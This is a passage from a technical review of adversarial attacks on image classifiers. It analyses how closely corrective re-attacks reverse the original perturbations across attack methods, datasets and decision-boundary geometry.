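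DeepFool's perturbations were also longer than necessary. On ResNet-18, they could be shrunk to about 90 per cent of their original length before the share that still fooled the network dropped sharply. The paper's own attack repeatedly runs DeepFool until the label changes, then projects the perturbation onto the boundary's normal at that point. This raised the cosines to 0.72 on ResNet-18 and 0.80 on WRN-28-10, and reduced the median attack length on WRN-28-10 from 0.26 to 0.09. Much of the missing alignment therefore came from the attack being inexact, which violates the first premise of the reversal argument.

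Treating the network as linear is easier to justify over a re-attack than over an attack, because the re-attack is much shorter. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report a curvature of about 74 for an ordinarily trained network, measured as the largest rate at which the input gradient changes, divided by the gradient's length. If that curvature held along the whole path, the gradient could change by at most about 6 per cent over a re-attack of length 0.0008, the mean that Morimoto and colleagues found for BIM against BIM. Over an attack of length 0.09, the same bound exceeds 600 per cent, which is too loose to be useful. This comparison is rough because the curvature and the re-attack length come from different networks. The gradient can be almost constant during the correction and still differ greatly from the gradients that shaped the attack.

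A theorem also supports the argument. For any angle, however small, there is a distance from the boundary within which the gradients at a point and at its nearest boundary point differ by less than that angle. But the theorem doesn't show that a given adversarial example is within that distance.

Paiton and colleagues directly measured how much the decision boundary bends in CIFAR-10 networks. The boundary between a test image and its adversarial example had a higher mean curvature than the boundary between two test images. It also bent more in the directions that attacks use than in random ones. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, flattened the boundary. The linear premise is thus least safe for ordinary networks where re-attacks take place.

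The same work suggests that a short attack need not point in nearly the same direction as the shortest one, and can even be perpendicular to it. For each of 100 images, an optimiser searched for up to 50 mutually perpendicular perturbations, making each as short as it could. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one perturbation to the next.

The cosine also depends on the choice of norm. Morimoto and colleagues state the minimal attack for a general norm, but the derivation gives a cosine of 1 only for L2. On the four-pixel classifier, the smallest L∞ attack changes every pixel by 0.05, which gives the cosine of 0.949 found earlier for signs. The smallest attack by total absolute change darkens the first pixel by 0.15 and leaves the rest unchanged. Its cosine with the raw-gradient correction is 2/√10, or 0.63, even though the classifier is linear.

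Several mild departures can add up to a large one. Their cosines multiply if their sideways components are perpendicular to one another, which is roughly what to expect of unrelated errors in thousands of dimensions. For example, taking signs of Gaussian gradients (0.80), a third class at 0.2 (0.945) and an attack slightly off the normal (0.72) would together give a cosine of 0.54.

### Where the attack direction comes from

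In the linear derivation, an attack follows the normal, but the derivation doesn't explain why the normal has its particular pattern of pixels. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) traces the pattern to the way a network stores its classes. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so moving along one feature's direction also changes other features.

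Their toy input is a list of numbers divided into k groups, and the right label is the group with the largest sum. The network compresses the input into m numbers, fewer than k, by multiplying it by an encoder matrix W. It then computes each class's logit from those m numbers with a weight vector v. The L2 change that most increases the lead of class t over class s is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(v_t − v_s).

They compared this prediction with successful PGD attacks. The mean cosine was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random perturbations averaged 0.00. Applying a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to the outputs gave the same mean cosines for the two larger settings. In a separate test with 90 classes, attacks that didn't use the gradient matched the prediction less well, with cosines of 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates the gradient from small trial changes,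 and 0.55 for Square Attack, a random search guided by the classifier's scores.

The high PGD cosines are partly to be expected, because the predicted direction is the gradient of a logit difference in a linear model and PGD follows a closely related gradient. Pulls from other classes, as in the three-class example, may partly explain why the cosines are below 1. The experiments that varied the amount of superposition are stronger evidence. When m equalled k, so that every class could have its own perpendicular direction, none of 1,000 attempted attacks changed the network's label without changing the true one. With m fixed at 2, increasing k from 2 to 8 lowered robust accuracy from 98.7 to 11.1 per cent.

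The arrangement of the classes matters as well as their number. When correlations in the training data forced separately trained networks into similar arrangements, 98 per cent of attacks on one network also fooled another, compared with 5 per cent when the data were uncorrelated. If two networks have the same arrangement up to a rotation, the formula gives them identical attack directions, and therefore identical correction directions.

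The evidence for image classifiers is less direct, since Stevinson and colleagues don't report a cosine between predicted and actual perturbations. They calculate how far an attack pushes each class's logit and correlate this with the overlap between that class's weight vector and v_t − v_s. They leave out the original and target classes, which would inflate the correlation. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they compressed its final representation to 2 dimensions and 0.16 when they compressed it to 10. For ResNet-50, it fell from 0.80 to 0.33.

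With ten classes, each of these profiles has only eight entries, so even a high correlation leaves most of a 3,072-dimensional perturbation undetermined. The effect is also strongest in networks with an artificial bottleneck, though without a bottleneck, heavy weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) still raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Their theory gives a reason why the way back from one class to another might be systematic, but they didn't measure corrections.

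### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

As defined so far, the smallest attack can move an image in any direction, including towards images that truly belong to the other class. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) compares a model with weights ŵ to a true linear rule with weights w*, and classifies attacks by their effect on the true score w* · x. An attack is consistent if it changes the model's label but leaves the true score unchanged, and inconsistent otherwise. Keeping the score unchanged is a stricter condition than preserving the true label, since a score can change without crossing zero.

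A consistent attack must be perpendicular to the true weights w*, so it can use only ŵ⊥, the part of the model's weights ŵ perpendicular to w*. An L2 attack of size ε exists under this constraint when ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ · x|. An unrestricted attack has to meet only the weaker condition ε‖ŵ‖ ≥ |ŵ · x|.

This changes the reversal cosine, because the defender's gradient still points along the whole of ŵ. If ρ is the cosine between the model's weights and the true ones, the smallest consistent attack has a reversal cosine of √(1 − ρ²). That is 0.87 for ρ = 0.5, 0.44 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.14 for ρ = 0.99. A gradient correction therefore resembles a reversal of the attacks that exploit the model's remaining errors less and less as the model's weights approach the true ones.

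Such attacks still exist in high dimensions. Vilucchio and colleagues give the exact probability that one exists for Gaussian inputs with equal variance in every direction. With ρ = 0.99 and an attack a tenth as long as a typical input, their formula gives about 11 per cent in 100 dimensions, 57 per cent in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, and almost 100 per cent in the 150,528 dimensions of a 224×224 colour image.

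An accurate classifier can combine a high reversal cosine with attacks that don't change the true label if its inputs vary more in some directions than in others, as images do. Suppose the true score varies between images with a standard deviation of 1, while a second, irrelevant direction varies by only 0.01. A model that gives these directions weights of 1 and 10 still classifies about 97 per cent of Gaussian inputs correctly, because the second direction rarely contributes much. The smallest attack moves mostly along the second direction, because its weight is larger. For an input with a true score of 1 and an average value in the second direction, this attack has a length of 0.1 and lowers the true score by only 1 per cent. The gradient correction points exactly back along it.

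## What angles have been measured for different attack methods?

The fullest set of measurements comes from the January 2026 paper by Morimoto and colleagues. They ran seven attacks on classifiers for three image datasets, then re-attacked the adversarial examples in three ways. Their mean reversal cosines range from 0.978, close to exact reversal, down to 0.001. The result depends on the attack, the re-attack, the dataset and how close the attack came to the shortest route.

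### The experiment

For each combination of attack and dataset, Morimoto and colleagues collected 1,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. All these attacks were untargeted. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers followed those in an earlier study of label correction by Kao and colleagues, and the ImageNet classifier was VGG-19, a convolutional network from 2014.

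The re-attacks were FGSM and BIM, which use the signs of the gradient, and DeepFool, which doesn't. Their settings match the defaults in the Foolbox documentation page *Gradient-based attacks*, although the paper doesn't give the Foolbox version. By default, FGSM tries 1,000 perturbation sizes in turn, and BIM searches for the smallest size limit that works. So neither attack uses a fixed ε, and both tend to stop soon after crossing the boundary.

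| Attack | MNIST, BIM re-attack | MNIST, DeepFool re-attack | CIFAR-10, BIM re-attack | CIFAR-10, DeepFool re-attack | ImageNet, BIM re-attack | ImageNet, DeepFool re-attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.232 | 0.266 | 0.451 | 0.367 | 0.324 | 0.319 |
| BIM | 0.583 | 0.503 | 0.833 | 0.585 | 0.619 | 0.500 |
| DeepFool | 0.359 | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.778 | 0.446 | 0.780 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.408 | 0.887 | 0.568 | 0.978 | 0.476 | 0.842 |
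| JSMA | 0.204 | 0.490 | 0.045 | 0.149 | 0.006 | 0.029 |
| LocalSearch | 0.061 | 0.117 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.384 | 0.827 | 0.208 | 0.342 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Chance (one standard deviation) | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |

FGSM and BIM re-attacks gave almost the same cosines, so one column can represent both. The cosines differ by at most 0.008, except for DeepFool attacks on MNIST (0.336 with FGSM, 0.359 with BIM). Such close agreement would be expected if the gradient hardly changes during a very short correction, because BIM would then repeat the signs that FGSM computed at the start. The corrections for DeepFool attacks on MNIST were unusually long.

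FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the attacks that use gradients across the whole image, all have cosines far above chance. The lowest, 0.232 for FGSM on MNIST, is 6.5 standard deviations above zero. The cosine for Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet, 0.842, is more than 300 standard deviations above zero.

With DeepFool as the re-attack, JSMA's cosine falls from 0.490 on MNIST to 0.029 on ImageNet, which is still 11 standard deviations from zero. With BIM as the re-attack, its ImageNet cosine is only about two standard deviations from zero. LocalSearch's cosine is within one standard deviation of zero on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whichever re-attack is used. The cosine for HopSkipJump, which uses only the classifier's predicted labels, is 23 standard deviations from zero on MNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10, but only about four on ImageNet.

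These multiples describe a single image, and a mean over 1,000 images is a much more sensitive test. Only LocalSearch on CIFAR-10 with a signed re-attack is compatible with isotropic chance by that test. Its mean is 0.001, with a standard error of about 0.0006. The paper has no comparison with mismatched pairs of images, so it is unknown how much of the remaining alignment is specific to each image.

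### How much do the signs explain?

On CIFAR-10, the cosine for Carlini-Wagner attacks is 0.978 (12 degrees) with a DeepFool re-attack and 0.568 (55 degrees) with a BIM or FGSM re-attack. The adversarial examples are the same in both cases, so each cosine describes a pair of methods rather than the Carlini-Wagner attack alone.

The sign operation seems the most likely cause. The BIM attack provides a check because it takes signs in the attack itself. Its cosine is 0.833 with a BIM re-attack and 0.585 with a DeepFool one. The cosine is therefore nearly the same whether the signed perturbation is the attack or the re-attack, as long as the other is unsigned. On ImageNet, the cosines for these two mixed pairings are also close, at 0.476 and 0.500.

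A stricter check compares several attacks. Each attack can be split into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. If the perpendicular part is unrelated to the gradient's signs, switching from an unsigned to a signed re-attack should multiply the cosine between attack and re-attack by the same factor for every attack. That factor is the cosine between the gradient and its sign vector.

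That factor is 0.58 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.62 for DeepFool and 0.61 for HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10, even though the attacks' unsigned cosines range from 0.342 to 0.978. It is 0.57 for both Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool on ImageNet, and 0.46 for both Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump on MNIST. This similarity between attacks is quite strong evidence for a common cause in the re-attack.

Taking the signs of the gradients could account for the whole drop, but only if the gradient entries are rather uneven in size. Gaussian entries would give a factor of 0.80 and Laplace entries 0.71, so a factor near 0.6 needs heavier tails than either. On MNIST, the blank margins around the digits may lower the factor further, because a signed re-attack can brighten those pixels by the full step even where the gradient is weak. Anyone with the networks could settle this by computing the cosine between each gradient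 and its signs, which Morimoto and colleagues don't report.

Unlike DeepFool, signed re-attacks also follow the cross-entropy gradient, which mixes in directions towards other classes. For a minimal attack in the three-class linear model, this mixing lowers the cosine to 0.866 at worst. Even then, taking signs would have to multiply the cosine by a further 0.67 or so to bring it from 0.978 down to 0.568, so the signs probably account for most of the difference.

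FGSM attacks and FGSM re-attacks both use only the sign of the gradient, so apart from clipping, each changes every pixel value by a fixed amount. The cosine is therefore the share of values that the re-attack moves back minus the share that it moves further away. On CIFAR-10 the cosine is 0.448, so the re-attack moves 72 per cent of the values back and 28 per cent further away. On ImageNet the cosine is 0.316, and the shares are 66 and 34 per cent.

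### Longer attacks have lower cosines

When both attack and re-attack use gradient signs, FGSM still scores much lower than BIM (0.448 against 0.833 on CIFAR-10), so the signs don't explain the difference. FGSM fixes its direction at the clean image and then travels, on average, more than four times as far as BIM, so the gradient may have turned considerably by the time FGSM crosses the boundary.

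*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes diagnosing this problem with a related measure, the cosine of the angle between an FGSM perturbation and a ten-step PGD perturbation of the same image. A small cosine suggests that the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the wider loss landscape, and that following it raises the loss only very close to the image. BIM can correct its direction because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

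For all seven attacks, the reversal cosine can be predicted from the attack's length by assuming that the boundary is flat. Suppose the boundary lies at distance m from the image, and an attack of total length L ends on it. The attack must move m perpendicular to the boundary, however far it also moves sideways, so its cosine with the perpendicular is m/L. A DeepFool re-attack follows that perpendicular, so the predicted reversal cosine is also m/L.

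The following table uses the shortest mean attack length on each dataset as an estimate of m. These lengths are 1.398 on MNIST and 0.157 on CIFAR-10, both from Carlini-Wagner, and 0.145 on ImageNet, from DeepFool.

| Attack | MNIST, predicted | MNIST, measured | CIFAR-10, predicted | CIFAR-10, measured | ImageNet, predicted | ImageNet, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
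| BIM | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| DeepFool | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| JSMA | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| LocalSearch | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

The prediction is crude because it divides one mean by another, the images may differ between attacks, and even the best attack may miss the shortest route. But it is within about 0.12 of the measured cosine for BIM, Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump on all three datasets. For these attacks, the reversal cosine seems to depend mainly on how much longer the attack's route was than necessary.

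On CIFAR-10, FGSM's cosine is higher than its length predicts. Given the factor of 0.6 for signs, FGSM would need a length of about 0.26 to cross a flat boundary. It needed 1.14, while BIM needed 0.27. The boundary must curve away from FGSM's straight path, but where the path meets it, the boundary evidently still faces partly towards the image, which would explain the higher cosine.

For DeepFool on MNIST, the cosine was 0.44, below the 0.78 expected for a flat boundary. Its adversarial examples were past the boundary, since the DeepFool re-attack had to move them 0.32 on average, compared with 0.001 after a Carlini-Wagner attack. The gradient that far inside the wrong class may point in quite a different direction from the gradient at the boundary.

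### Two kinds of sparse attack

Morimoto and colleagues group JSMA and LocalSearch as attacks that change pixels greedily, and attribute their low cosines to the fact that changing a few pixels isn't the shortest way across the boundary. This explanation fits JSMA on MNIST well, where length alone predicts a cosine of 0.47 and the measured value is 0.49. But on ImageNet both attacks' cosines fall well below the prediction, apparently for different reasons.

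For a signed re-attack, the sparsity of the attack limits how high the cosine can be. The limit is about 0.20 for the share of values that JSMA changed in its original tests on handwritten digits. Morimoto and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.204 on MNIST. The match is partly luck, since the networks and the attack's goals were different, but it suggests that the correction pushes nearly all the attacked pixels in the right direction.

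The same reasoning could explain the low values on CIFAR-10. If an attack changed six of the 3,072 input values by equal amounts, each with the correct sign, the signed cosine would be 0.044, almost exactly the measured value. At JSMA's mean perturbation length, each of the six values would change by about 0.3, which is possible.

JSMA uses the gradient to choose pixels, so they tend to be ones to which the network is sensitive. A DeepFool re-attack gives these pixels more weight than a signed re-attack does. Switching from the signed re-attack to DeepFool raises JSMA's cosine by a factor of 2.4 on MNIST, 3.3 on CIFAR-10 and nearly 5 on ImageNet, compared with 1.7 for Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10. The correction seems to change the attacked pixels again, and its cosine is low mostly because it also changes other pixels.

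LocalSearch, by contrast, changes five pixels per round for up to 150 rounds by default, according to Foolbox's *Score-based attacks*. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no single change can exceed 1, and an attack vector with a large length must change many values. It follows that if a signed correction moved every attacked value the right way, its mean cosine would be at least the attack's mean length divided by √d.

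For LocalSearch, the highest cosine that sparsity allows is 0.26 on MNIST, 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 on ImageNet. The measured cosines with a BIM re-attack are 0.061, 0.001 and 0.001, so sparsity can't explain why they are this low. On CIFAR-10, the correction reaches about 1 per cent of the available alignment, which means that it moves the attacked pixels further in the direction of the attack nearly as much as it moves them back.

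A likely reason is that the attack changes pixels by large amounts. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so at the attacked image it need not point towards undoing a change that spans much of the brightness range. A much smaller change to a different set of pixels may be enough to leave the wrong class.

### HopSkipJump and the unfinished attack

Corrections largely reverse HopSkipJump, a black-box attack, on MNIST but not on ImageNet. Its cosine on MNIST is 0.827, close to Carlini-Wagner's 0.887. On ImageNet it is at most 0.011, against 0.842 for Carlini-Wagner, which is gradient-based. HopSkipJump uses no gradients on either dataset, so the lack of gradients alone doesn't explain the ImageNet result.

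The attack finds small perturbations much less reliably on some datasets than on others. The mean L2 length of its perturbations is 1.14 times Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST and three times on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet its perturbations are far from minimal, with a mean length 150 times Carlini-Wagner's (23.07 compared with 0.154). A perturbation of length 23 shifts a typical pixel value by about 15 brightness levels out of 255.

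Chen and colleagues proved that the cosine between HopSkipJump's perturbation and the gradient at the boundary tends to 1 as the attack proceeds. The proof assumes two classes, a smooth score and exact gradients, and its bound on the gap between the cosine and 1 shrinks more slowly than 1/√t after t iterations. Under these conditions, HopSkipJump, which uses only the classifier's labels, approaches the same direction as DeepFool, perpendicular to the boundary. HopSkipJump starts from an image blended with random noise, so if it stops early, its perturbation will be mostly noise, which in 150,528 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, including the gradient.

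Other experiments suggest that these runs were far from finished. On a ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet, Chen and colleagues found a median perturbation length of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) is a better comparison because it reports means, taken over 1,000 ImageNet images. Against a vision transformer, HopSkipJump's mean length was 37.8 after 1,000 queries, 19.4 after 2,000 and 5.6 after 10,000. A mean of 23 would correspond to fewer than 2,000 queries on that network.

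But the attack's query budget should have been much larger. Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* lists defaults of 64 iterations and 100 initial queries for estimating the gradient. If the number of queries per estimate grows with the square root of the iteration number, as in the original method, the estimates alone use about 34,500 queries. Something other than a small default budget must therefore have limited the attack, perhaps a different version of the library or a problem specific to VGG-19.

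Morimoto and colleagues suggest that HopSkipJump occasionally fails to find a suitable adversarial example. That would explain the high mean length, since a few very large perturbations can dominate an average, but it doesn't fit the mean cosine. If 90 per cent of the attacks had reached a length of 0.84, the flat-boundary estimate would give each of those a cosine of about 0.17, and the overall mean would be around 0.15 instead of 0.011. Unless many negative cosines cancelled the positive ones, the typical run must have ended far from the shortest route. HopSkipJump's mean lengths were also high in their targeted attacks, at 40 to 53 on ImageNet.

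For the low ImageNet cosine itself, they offer two explanations, a larger search space and more complex decision boundaries. The search space certainly matters. Sign-OPT, another label-only attack, estimates a direction from random trial steps in much the same way as HopSkipJump. For q queries in d dimensions, *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* gives a formula that makes the mean squared cosine between its estimate and the true direction

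(2(q − 1)/π + 1) / d.

With 100 queries, a typical cosine is 0.29 for images the size of those in MNIST, 0.14 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) likewise attributes large errors in the estimated perpendicular to having far fewer queries than dimensions. This would slow the attack, so it supports the view that the attack hadn't converged. But it can't be the full explanation, because Chen and colleagues got much further with images of the same size.

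The evidence for complex boundaries is weaker. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, note that some label-only attacks treat the boundary as flat because it tends to curve little near data, but that modern networks also have narrow, sharply curved regions where this approximation fails. An attack of length 23 may well end up in such a region. However, the cosine of 0.842 for Carlini-Wagner comes from the same VGG-19 network, so near the images its boundary is simple enough for a correction to nearly reverse the attack. Curvature also isn't needed to explain the result, since a flat boundary would already give a cosine below 0.01 at length 23.

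Running HopSkipJump for longer on the same images and plotting the cosine against the perturbation length would test whether the cosine is low because the attack had not finished. If so, the cosine should rise as the length falls, though it might not rise very far with a realistic number of queries, since the estimate is only 0.17 at a length of 0.84.

### Would newer networks give the same angles?

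There seems to be no published replication of these measurements on newer architectures. The closest evidence comes from the *SuperDeepFool* experiments on CIFAR-10, where DeepFool perturbations aligned poorly with the gradient on deeper networks, with a cosine of only 0.14 on ResNet-18. If other classes play little part, this value can be compared with the 0.778 that Morimoto and colleagues found for DeepFool against DeepFool, so repeating their measurement on ResNet-18 might give a much lower value.

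Depth can't be the only reason, because VGG-19 has 19 layers and still gave 0.780. More accurate attacks recovered much of the alignment on the deeper networks, so the high Carlini-Wagner values may carry over to such networks better than the DeepFool values, but nobody appears to have checked.

The missing spreads matter less when the mean cosine is close to 1. Because a cosine can't exceed 1, a mean of 0.978 implies that at most 4.4 per cent of images have a cosine below 0.5. A mean near 0.5 puts no useful limit on that share. The cosines cover only untargeted attacks on images. The paper also tests corrections on targeted attacks and on speech recognition, but reports no angles for either.

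## How can a correction succeed when it is nearly perpendicular to the attack?

On CIFAR-10, re-attacks on LocalSearch examples have a mean reversal cosine between 0.001 and 0.008, so they undo almost none of the attack. Yet they restore the right label about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for guessing at random among the nine other classes.

In their main experiment on untargeted attacks, Morimoto and colleagues tested three re-attacks against seven attacks on three image datasets. Success rates ranged from 91.1 to 100 per cent. They also tried five attacks on a network that recognises ten spoken commands, and the re-attacks restored at least 97.9 per cent of the labels.

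A higher cosine does not mean that re-attacks succeed more often. On ImageNet, FGSM examples have a cosine of about 0.32, and re-attacks restore the labels of 92 to 93 per cent of them. LocalSearch examples have a cosine of 0.001, but re-attacks restore 98 to 99 per cent. For HopSkipJump examples, the cosine is at most 0.011 and re-attacks restore at least 99.7 per cent.

### Crossing a boundary without cancelling the attack

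The lengths of the corrections explain most of how a nearly perpendicular correction can succeed. On CIFAR-10, BIM corrections are far too short to cancel the BIM attacks before them. Their mean length multiplied by their mean cosine of 0.833 is about 0.0007, or 0.25 per cent of the mean attack length. The classifier returns the right label even though the other 99.75 per cent of the attack stays in the image.

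The same calculation for all seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with BIM as the re-attack, gives:

| Attack | Length of attack | Length of correction | Share of attack undone | Right label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.196 | 0.0047 | 1.1% | 100% |
| BIM | 0.270 | 0.0008 | 0.25% | 100% |
| FGSM | 1.139 | 0.0046 | 0.18% | 99.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.157 | 0.0005 | 0.18% | 100% |
| JSMA | 0.724 | 0.0064 | 0.04% | 99.3% |
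| HopSkipJump | 0.468 | 0.0001 | 0.004% | 100% |
| LocalSearch | 5.756 | 0.0305 | 0.0005% | 91.1% |

The shares are approximate because they come from mean lengths and mean cosines rather than individual images, but no plausible variation between images would make the corrections cancel much of the attack. Even corrections with high cosines work by moving the image across a very close decision boundary rather than by removing the attack, and a correction with a cosine near zero can also move the image across that boundary.

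The four-pixel classifier from earlier has the score s = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2x₄ − 0.9, and its coefficients w = (2, −1, 1, −2) give the normal to its boundary. Suppose an attacker changes the panda image (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4) by (−0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.3). This change is large but parallel to the boundary, so the score stays at 0.3. The attacker then adds −0.031w, which lowers the score to −0.01 and changes the label to gibbon.

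A correction of 0.0011w raises the score to 0.001 and restores the panda label. The whole attack has a length of 0.608, and the correction has a length of 0.0035. Their reversal cosine is 0.16, an angle of 81 degrees, and the correction undoes less than 0.1 per cent of the attack. If the attack moved further sideways, the cosine would be closer to zero, but the same correction would still work.

In general, let m be the distance of the adversarial example past a flat boundary, and let n be the normal of length 1 that points back towards the right class. The correction crosses the boundary when

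δ' · n > m.

The attack affects this condition only through m and the point where it lands. Its sideways component does not appear in the condition, though that component may account for nearly all of the attack's length and therefore nearly all of its direction.

If the cosine between the correction and the normal is k, the correction must have a length of at least m/k, so a poorly aimed correction can still succeed by being longer. The cosines on CIFAR-10 suggested that taking the signs of a correction multiplies its cosine with the normal by about 0.6. A DeepFool correction follows the normal, so if the boundary is flat, it should be about 0.6 times as long as a signed one. The ratio of the mean lengths is between 0.60 and 0.70 for every attack except HopSkipJump, six of the seven. The boundary on CIFAR-10 therefore seems nearly flat over the distance that a correction covers. The pattern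 does not hold on MNIST, where some DeepFool corrections were far longer than the signed ones.

FGSM corrections are less useful for estimating that distance. On ImageNet their mean lengths are all between 0.019 and 0.024, whatever the attack. A change of 0.00005 to every pixel value has a length of 0.0194, and the same change per value also matches the shortest FGSM corrections on the other two datasets. That change was probably the smallest step the search tried, so many of these corrections may have gone well past the boundary.

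LocalSearch examples lie deeper in the wrong class than examples from the other attacks. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool needs a perturbation with a mean length of 0.0194 to move them out, compared with 0.0005 for BIM examples. When Morimoto and colleagues limited an FGSM re-attack to a change of 0.001 per pixel value, its success on LocalSearch examples fell from 91.1 to 76.2 per cent, but it stayed above 98 per cent on examples from the other six attacks.

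A flat boundary still gives a small positive cosine, because the attack must have crossed it. A cosine of exactly zero requires a boundary that bends. For example, if the wrong class is a narrow strip running into the region of the right class, an attack could enter at the tip and travel along the strip, while the shortest way out is through the side. Morimoto and colleagues similarly suggest that corrections have near-zero cosines because the adversarial example sits in a convex part of the wrong class that protrudes towards the right one.

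### What random noise shows about the boundary

If an adversarial example is this close to the boundary, random noise might also move it back across. Morimoto and colleagues tested this by making 25 copies of each example, adding random noise of a fixed L2 length to each copy and taking the majority label. On CIFAR-10, noise of length 1 restored 81.8 per cent of labels after Carlini-Wagner attacks but only 17.0 per cent after LocalSearch. No other length they tried restored more labels after either attack.

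Noise of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions typically moves an image only 0.018 in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Judging by its DeepFool correction, a Carlini-Wagner example is about 0.0003 past the boundary, so the noise is almost equally likely to leave it on either side. For a LocalSearch example 0.0194 past the boundary, only about 14 per cent of the noisy copies would cross back if the boundary were flat.

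A clean image is much safer. Sutton and colleagues prove that if a flat boundary lies at distance m, noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r crosses it with probability at most

½ (1 − m²/r²)^(d/2).

The bound is about 10⁻¹⁷ when m = 0.157 (the mean length of the Carlini-Wagner attacks) and r = 1. For an example 0.0003 from the boundary, the bound is almost exactly one half.

Results from real networks do not always match this formula. Sutton and colleagues lengthened their random perturbations of CIFAR-10 images from five to ten times the length of the attack. For the median pair of classes, about 41 per cent of the attackable test images then changed label under at least one of the 2,000 perturbations tried on each. The formula gives each perturbation only about a one in ten million chance of changing the label. Either the boundaries are curved, or the attacks were longer than necessary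 and the boundary was closer than their length suggested.

The 81.8 per cent also conflicts with a flat boundary. With a flat boundary, no more than half of the noisy copies should return on average, so a majority vote shouldn't restore most of the labels. Morimoto and colleagues see this as further evidence that the wrong class protrudes into the right one. The protrusion needn't be sharp. If the boundary curved around the example like a sphere with a radius of 28, noise of length 1 would move the copies an extra 0.018 towards the right class, and about 84 per cent of them would return.

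However, Paiton and colleagues found the opposite tendency near clean images. In their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, the boundary bowed away from the image on average, and they argue against the idea that sharp protrusions cause adversarial examples. The two results may be compatible, because the networks differ and noise of length 1 covers a much wider area than a curvature measurement at a single point. The shape of these regions is still unclear, and the success of noise is only indirect evidence about it.

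### Which class lies beyond the boundary?

A correction that moves an input out of the wrong class restores the original label only if the correct class is on the other side of the boundary. Untargeted attacks make this likely. If an attack stops at the first change of label, the input has only just left the correct class, so the high success rates are partly due to the test's design.

Targeted attacks remove this advantage. Morimoto and colleagues ranked the classes by the classifier's confidence in them for the clean image, with the right class first, and aimed attacks at the second to fifth. The re-attacks remained untargeted because a defender wouldn't know the right class. The CIFAR-10 results below are for re-attacks that used the same method as the attack:

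| Rank of target class | FGSM attack length | Labels restored after FGSM | BIM attack length | Labels restored after BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.064 | 95.7% | 0.266 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 6.075 | 27.0% | 0.348 | 93.7% |
| 4 | 8.547 | 15.2% | 0.399 | 89.8% |
| 5 | 9.179 | 12.2% | 0.444 | 84.8% |

For FGSM attacks on the fifth-ranked class, the correction is hardly better than a guess. When BIM is the re-attack, the paper lists the same four success rates for Carlini-Wagner attacks as for BIM attacks, so one of the two rows may be a copying error. The other re-attacks give similar figures for the fifth-ranked class, at 84.7 and 85.6 per cent after a BIM attack.

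Length alone doesn't explain the failures, because a long attack can still leave an image next to the correct class. FGSM attacks on the third-ranked class are about as long as untargeted LocalSearch attacks (6.1 compared with 5.8), but re-attacks restore 27 per cent of the labels after FGSM and 91 per cent after LocalSearch. On ImageNet, FGSM attacks on the fifth-ranked class and untargeted HopSkipJump attacks both have a mean length of about 23, but re-attacks restore 14 to 16 per cent of the labels after FGSM and nearly all of them after HopSkipJump.

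If FGSM's straight line crosses other classes before it reaches the target class, the shortest way out of the target class may lead back into one of them, as in the earlier three-class example. BIM can change direction, so it can reach a part of the target class that is much closer to the original image and more likely to border the right class. The success rates fit this explanation, but Morimoto and colleagues illustrate it with only two examples and don't count how often a third class lay in between.

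Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022) also studied reversal, but without using an angle or a correction. In *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, they measured how often they could recover the original class from the wrong label alone. They attacked half of a set of 36,500 photographs of 365 kinds of scene, recorded which original classes led to each wrong class, and used these records to guess the original classes for the other half.

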